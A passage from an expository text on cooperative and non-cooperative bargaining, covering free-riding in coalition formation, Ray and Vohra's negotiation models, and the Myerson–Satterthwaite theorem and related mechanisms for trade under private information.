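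| People | How many can end up contributing | Gain per contributor | Gain per free rider | Total gain | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | – | 16 | 16 |

If one of four people left, three would remain, and one of those would leave as well. The first leaver would then be free-riding on a pair and gaining 1, no more than each person gains from the full agreement. If one of five people left, the other four would stay together, so the person who left would be better off. In this model, an agreement that includes everyone is stable only if the number of people is a power of two. That pattern shouldn't be taken literally, but it is plausible that a large agreement can last if each member believes that leaving would set off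 a long chain of departures.

Without that belief, very little cooperation survives. Suppose everyone decides once, simultaneously, whether to join, and those who join then choose what is best for their group. Each member of a group of *s* gains *s*/4, but would gain (*s* − 1)/2 by staying out while the others joined. Staying out is better whenever *s* is more than 2, so only two people join, however many would benefit. With 100 people, an agreement among all of them would bring a total gain of 2,500, while an agreement between two brings 99. The freedom to stay out can also undermine the negotiated contracts that Paltseva and Ellingsen study.

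A rule that compels everyone to take part would solve this, but it requires more outside power than contract law normally provides, because a court that enforces contracts can't force anyone to sign one.

### Bargaining over who joins

Ray and Vohra (1999) model the negotiation step by step, building on Rubinstein's game of alternating offers and its extension to coalitions by Chatterjee, Dutta, Ray and Sengupta. One player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth, which can depend on how everyone else ends up grouped. The other members of the proposed coalition respond in turn. If they all accept, the coalition leaves the negotiation and the remaining players bargain among themselves. If someone refuses, that player makes the next proposal after a delay that reduces the players' payoffs.

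Some players may be left out even when outsiders have no effect on a coalition's worth. Suppose players 1 and 2 can produce 3 together, all three players can produce 4, and no other coalition can produce anything. The core isn't empty, since it includes 1.5 each for players 1 and 2 and 1 for player 3. But suppose each round of delay reduces payoffs by 10% and player 1 proposes first. Including player 3 would add 1 to the total, but player 3 would demand about 1.04 because refusing would let player 3 propose next. Player 1 therefore makes a deal with player 2 alone, and they produce 3 instead of 4. If player 3 had proposed first, all three would have agreed.

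Players may also delay on purpose if they would rather be left out. In an example with five players, any four who form a coalition get 1.5 each and the fifth gets 2. In one equilibrium, a particular player, if chosen to begin, makes an offer that the others are sure to refuse. They then make a deal without that player, who gets 2 minus the cost of the delay. In another equilibrium, two players hold out this way and end up with about 4 each as a pair, while the other three settle for about 1 each. Who holds out depends on what the players expect of one another. Akira Okada found that choosing proposers at random eliminates such delays if coalitions never lose by merging and outsiders don't affect their worth.

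Eric Maskin studied external effects with a different procedure, which gives the Shapley value in three-player games that have no such effects. According to Serrano, whether the procedure remains efficient when there are external effects depends on whether they are positive or negative. In the examples above, the direction also affects whether players want to join. When a merger helps outsiders, as a cartel or a public-goods agreement does, each player would like to stay out while the others merge. Players have a reason to join when a merger would harm them if they were left out.

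These inefficient outcomes may not last if the players can renegotiate. In the public-goods example where the leaver gets 2 and the others get 0.25 each, the pair could offer the leaver 2.2 to come back and keep 0.4 each, so all three would gain. Ray and Vohra accept that the outcome should be efficient if people can always renegotiate. But the leaver can demand 2.2 only because they have already left, and they give up that advantage by returning. One of the two players who now get 0.4 could then leave and expect 2.

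Their models avoid this problem by assuming that departures are final, so the inefficiency they find depends partly on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a firm that has built its own factory, but less so for a country that can rejoin a treaty at any time. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) surveys later models in which coalitions can break up and form again while their members collect payoffs. Even if the players in these models eventually reach an efficient agreement, they may lose a good deal before they do.

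## Do enforceable agreements suffice when players have private information?

Two players who know each other's payoffs can usually reach the joint optimum if a court enforces their contract, because no one else can stay out of the agreement and free-ride. But a seller seldom knows how much a buyer would pay, and the buyer has good reason not to reveal it. When valuations are hidden, two players may fail to make a deal that would benefit both, even if a court enforces contracts perfectly.

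### One buyer and one seller

Suppose an object is worth *w* to its owner and *v* to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own valuation and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The valuations are independent, and both people care only about their average monetary gain. At the joint optimum, they trade whenever *v* is greater than *w*. This happens half the time, and their average combined gain is 1/6, counting the cases without a trade as zero.

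An umpire could ask the buyer and seller for their valuations and set a price halfway between them. If both were honest, they would make every beneficial trade. But a seller who slightly overstates their valuation gets a better price and loses only trades that would have brought very little profit. Buyers have the same reason to understate theirs.

Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed what happens when both traders allow for this in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their model, a *double auction*, the traders submit sealed prices and trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the seller asks 2*w*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, except that traders with no chance of a deal state their valuations. They therefore trade only if *v* exceeds *w* by at least 1/4.

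For example, a seller with a valuation of 0.3 asks 0.45. A buyer with a valuation of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and they trade. A buyer with a valuation of 0.5 bids about 0.42, so there is no deal, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have benefited both. The auction loses 7/16 of the beneficial trades, but because these are the ones with the least to gain, the average gain is still 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that would be achieved if every beneficial trade took place.

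Letting the seller name a take-it-or-leave-it price does worse here. The seller asks (1 + *w*)/2, and the average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. By symmetry, the average gain is the same if the buyer names the price. Hartline reports that when valuations follow other probability distributions, choosing at random who makes such an offer always achieves at least half the gains of the best feasible procedure, and at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the gains under full efficiency.

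### Why no procedure is fully efficient

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can solve this problem completely. A perfect procedure would have four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the object always ends up with the person who values it more.
- *Voluntary participation*: traders who know their own valuation never expect to lose by taking part.
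- *No outside subsidy*: the seller receives only what the buyer pays.
- *Incentive compatibility*: neither trader gains by misreporting their valuation if the other is honest.

Under the theorem, these properties are incompatible if the valuations are independent, each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. The theorem also assumes that traders are risk-neutral and value money one for one.

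The result covers every bargaining procedure, including alternating offers, because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any procedure, an umpire could ask both players for their valuations, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither player could gain by lying to the umpire, because that player could then also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which can't happen in an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which players report honestly.

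Comparing two buyers whose valuations differ by 0.01 shows why the four properties conflict. The buyer with the higher valuation could copy the other's behaviour, get the object just as often on the same terms, and gain 0.01 more each time they got it. So a buyer's expected gain must rise with their valuation at a rate at least equal to their chance of getting the object. Under full efficiency, a buyer with valuation *v* gets the object with probability *v*, and must therefore expect a gain of at least *v*²/2. This averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with valuation *w* must expect at least (1 − *w*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together, the buyer and seller must gain at least 1/3 on average, but trade produces an average gain of only 1/6.

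A payment rule based on the work of the economist William Vickrey fills this gap with outside money. If the traders make a deal, the buyer pays the seller's reported valuation and the seller receives the buyer's. A trader's report then affects whether they trade but not their own price, so honesty is always best. If the seller's valuation is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and somebody else has to provide the other 0.4. Each trader gets the entire gain from trade, so the subsidy has to equal that gain, which averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller average subsidy would be enough.

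Without a subsidy, the traders must give up some beneficial deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example, under any rules, *v* must exceed *w* by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that take place. If every beneficial trade took place, the average difference would be only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest differences raises the average while sacrificing the least gain, and the average reaches 1/2 when all trades with a difference below 1/4 are dropped. The double auction has this same cut-off, so no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can do better than 9/64.

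The auction doesn't guarantee even that much, because it has other equilibria. If the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) cites Leininger, Linhart and Radner's finding that the auction has infinitely many equilibria, with total gains ranging from the best feasible level down to zero. It also reports that Palfrey and Srivastava found a way to modify the auction so that every equilibrium reaches the best feasible level.

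The traders must also be able to commit to not bargaining again if the auction fails. The seller who asked 0.45 and the buyer who bid 0.42 would both like to try again. But if they expected a second chance, they would have less reason to name a reasonable price the first time.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their valuation

A subsidy is one way around the theorem. Another is to sign the contract before people learn their valuations. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that efficiency, honesty and a balanced budget are then compatible, provided people can't withdraw later.

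In the example, the buyer could pay the seller 1/4 + (*v*² − *w*²)/2, using the reported valuations, whether or not the object changes hands. (If this is negative, the seller pays the buyer.) The object goes to whoever reports the higher valuation. Raising a report of *r* slightly would increase the buyer's chance of getting the object by a small amount, and increase their payment by *r* times that amount. The buyer therefore gains from raising the report only until it reaches their true valuation. The seller has a similar reason to be honest.

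Before learning their valuations, both traders expect to gain 1/12, so both would sign. Once they know their valuations, a buyer who finds the object worthless still expects to pay 1/12. Any buyer with a valuation below about 0.41, and any seller with one above about 0.59, would rather withdraw. An enforceable agreement is enough for full efficiency here only if the players sign it early and the court holds them to it even after they learn that they are likely to lose.

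### More people

Adding people has opposite effects on private and public goods. With six buyers and six sellers who each trade one unit, and uniform valuations as before, the best trading procedure achieves 99.31% of the possible gains. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) takes this figure from work by Gresik and Satterthwaite. In a large market, a single trader has little influence on the price, so they gain little by misstating their valuation.

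For public goods, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that work like Vickrey's. Everyone reports what a project is worth to them. If the reported values add up to more than the cost, the project goes ahead, and each person pays the cost minus the total value the others reported. The first unit in the contribution game costs 5 and is worth 4 to each of two players. If neither knows the other's valuation, each does best under this rule by reporting 4. Each then pays 5 − 4 = 1, which leaves 3 of the cost uncovered. This shortfall equals the net gain, as it did for the buyer and seller.

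The method of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet can balance this budget too, but only if everyone has to take part. If participation is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, free-riding becomes severe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites an example by Mailath and Postlewaite in which the chance of funding a project falls to zero as the group grows, although everyone knows they could all be better off with it. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French villages, where these decisions had to be unanimous.

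### Does it matter who owns the object first?

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example in which initial ownership determines whether full efficiency is possible. An object is worth 0 or 80 to one person and 20 or 100 to the other. Each person's two possible values are equally likely, and one person's value is independent of the other's.

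Suppose the first person owns the object. Trade would then benefit both people unless the owner values the object at 80 and the other person values it at 20. If an umpire set the price halfway between their reported valuations, and the other person reported honestly, an owner who values the object at 0 would gain 30 on average by telling the truth and 45 by claiming 80. Even under the best procedure, a beneficial trade fails to happen one time in twelve.

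Now suppose the second person owns it. The only beneficial trade is from an owner who values it at 20 to a buyer who values it at 80. The umpire can simply propose a price of 50, which both accept in that case and at least one refuses in every other. The object always ends up with the person who values it more. (Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply because each person has only two possible valuations.)

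Shared ownership can help even when valuations may fall anywhere in an interval. Cramton and colleagues prove that equal partners can always transfer an asset to whichever of them values it most, provided their valuations are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. Under the same conditions, this is never possible if one of them owns the whole asset. With two partners and uniform valuations from 0 to 1, it is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

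Equal partners can use another sealed-bid auction, in which the higher bidder buys the other's half at a price equal to half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, a partner who values the whole asset at *x* bids 2*x*/3 + 1/6. Both partners use this formula, so the one with the higher valuation always wins. In the auction between a seller and a buyer, the seller asks 1/6 more than a buyer with the same valuation would bid, which prevents some beneficial trades. Equal partners don't know in advance which of them will buy, so a partner who bids too high to raise the price of their own half may have to buy the other half at that price.

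Cramton and colleagues apply this to a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to award mobile telephone licences by lottery. The winner would be the sole owner, so resale might not move the licence to the company that valued it most. They suggest that the applicants instead pool their chances to become equal partners, then bid among themselves for the licence.

Both of Coase's conclusions can therefore fail when valuations are hidden. Bargaining may be inefficient, and the result may depend on who has the rights at first. In the uniform example, the average loss would be the same if the buyer started with the object, but whoever started with it would keep it whenever the two valuations were within 1/4 of each other. In Myerson's example and in partnerships, the initial allocation also affects the size of the loss.

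Myerson suggests treating the need to elicit honest reports as a source of transaction costs. The Coase theorem then remains true, since it assumes there are no such costs. But these costs remain even if talking is free, rights are clear and courts are perfect, so a government that assigns rights carelessly can't count on the parties to correct its mistakes.

Lack of knowledge is less of a problem when nobody exploits it. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) models a polluting firm and its victim, who both learn their own payoffs by trial and error over many rounds. The victim can learn which payments to offer so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But this result assumes that the polluter learns to take the most profitable action given the offers, and so doesn't refuse good offers to make the victim pay more.

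The theorem also depends on how people value money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two traders with hidden valuations can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if wealth effects are large enough, and that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. So although wealth effects undermine Coase's claim that the result doesn't depend on who has the rights, they may make an efficient result easier to reach when information is private.

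### What should count as the cooperative outcome?

Players who can sign binding agreements still need a reason to reveal their valuations, because a court can enforce a payment or a delivery but can't make people honest about something only they know. It therefore seems unfair to compare self-interested bargaining with the outcome an all-knowing planner would choose.

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency. They differ in whether they require incentive compatibility and in how much people know when they judge a procedure. A procedure is *incentive efficient* if no other incentive-compatible procedure would be better for everyone. If traders must also be free to refuse after learning their valuations, the double auction's 9/64 is the most any agreement could achieve, so the gap between cooperative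 and non-cooperative play disappears.

The comparison depends on that freedom to refuse, because the contract based on d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's method is also incentive-compatible and achieves the full 1/6. So 9/64 is the right benchmark for strangers who already know their valuations when they meet. For business partners who could have signed a contract years earlier, the benchmark is 1/6, and the auction falls short of it.

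Private information can also prevent the players from choosing the largest total first and then dividing it as they like. In Myerson's example, with the first person as the owner, the seller is either eager (the object is worth 0 to them) or reluctant (it is worth 80), and the buyer is either eager (100) or reluctant (20). In the procedures below, two eager traders always trade at 50 and two reluctant ones never trade. The procedures differ in how often an eager trader and a reluctant one trade, and at what price.

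| Chance of a deal between an eager and a reluctant trader | Reluctant trader's average gain | Eager trader's average gain | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 5/8 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 31.3 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Full efficiency would give a total of 35. Reluctant traders can gain only if they get a better price, which tempts eager traders to pose as reluctant. To remove this temptation, the procedure must make deals with reluctant traders less likely. All three procedures are incentive efficient once people know their own valuations, because none is better than another for both kinds of trader. Myerson's generalisation of Nash's bargaining solution selects the last one, which has the smallest total. So even a standard cooperative solution can give up some of the possible gain to make reluctant traders better off.

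Traders who already know their valuations may also reveal information by the procedure they ask for. For example, a seller who argues for the first row is probably eager to sell. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone might vote to abandon an incentive-efficient procedure, and they call procedures that survive such votes *durable*. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) finds that revealing information this way can limit what people achieve by negotiating a contract after they learn their valuations. But he also shows that under at least one set of rules for choosing the procedure, they can achieve the same incentive-efficient results as people who committed beforehand.
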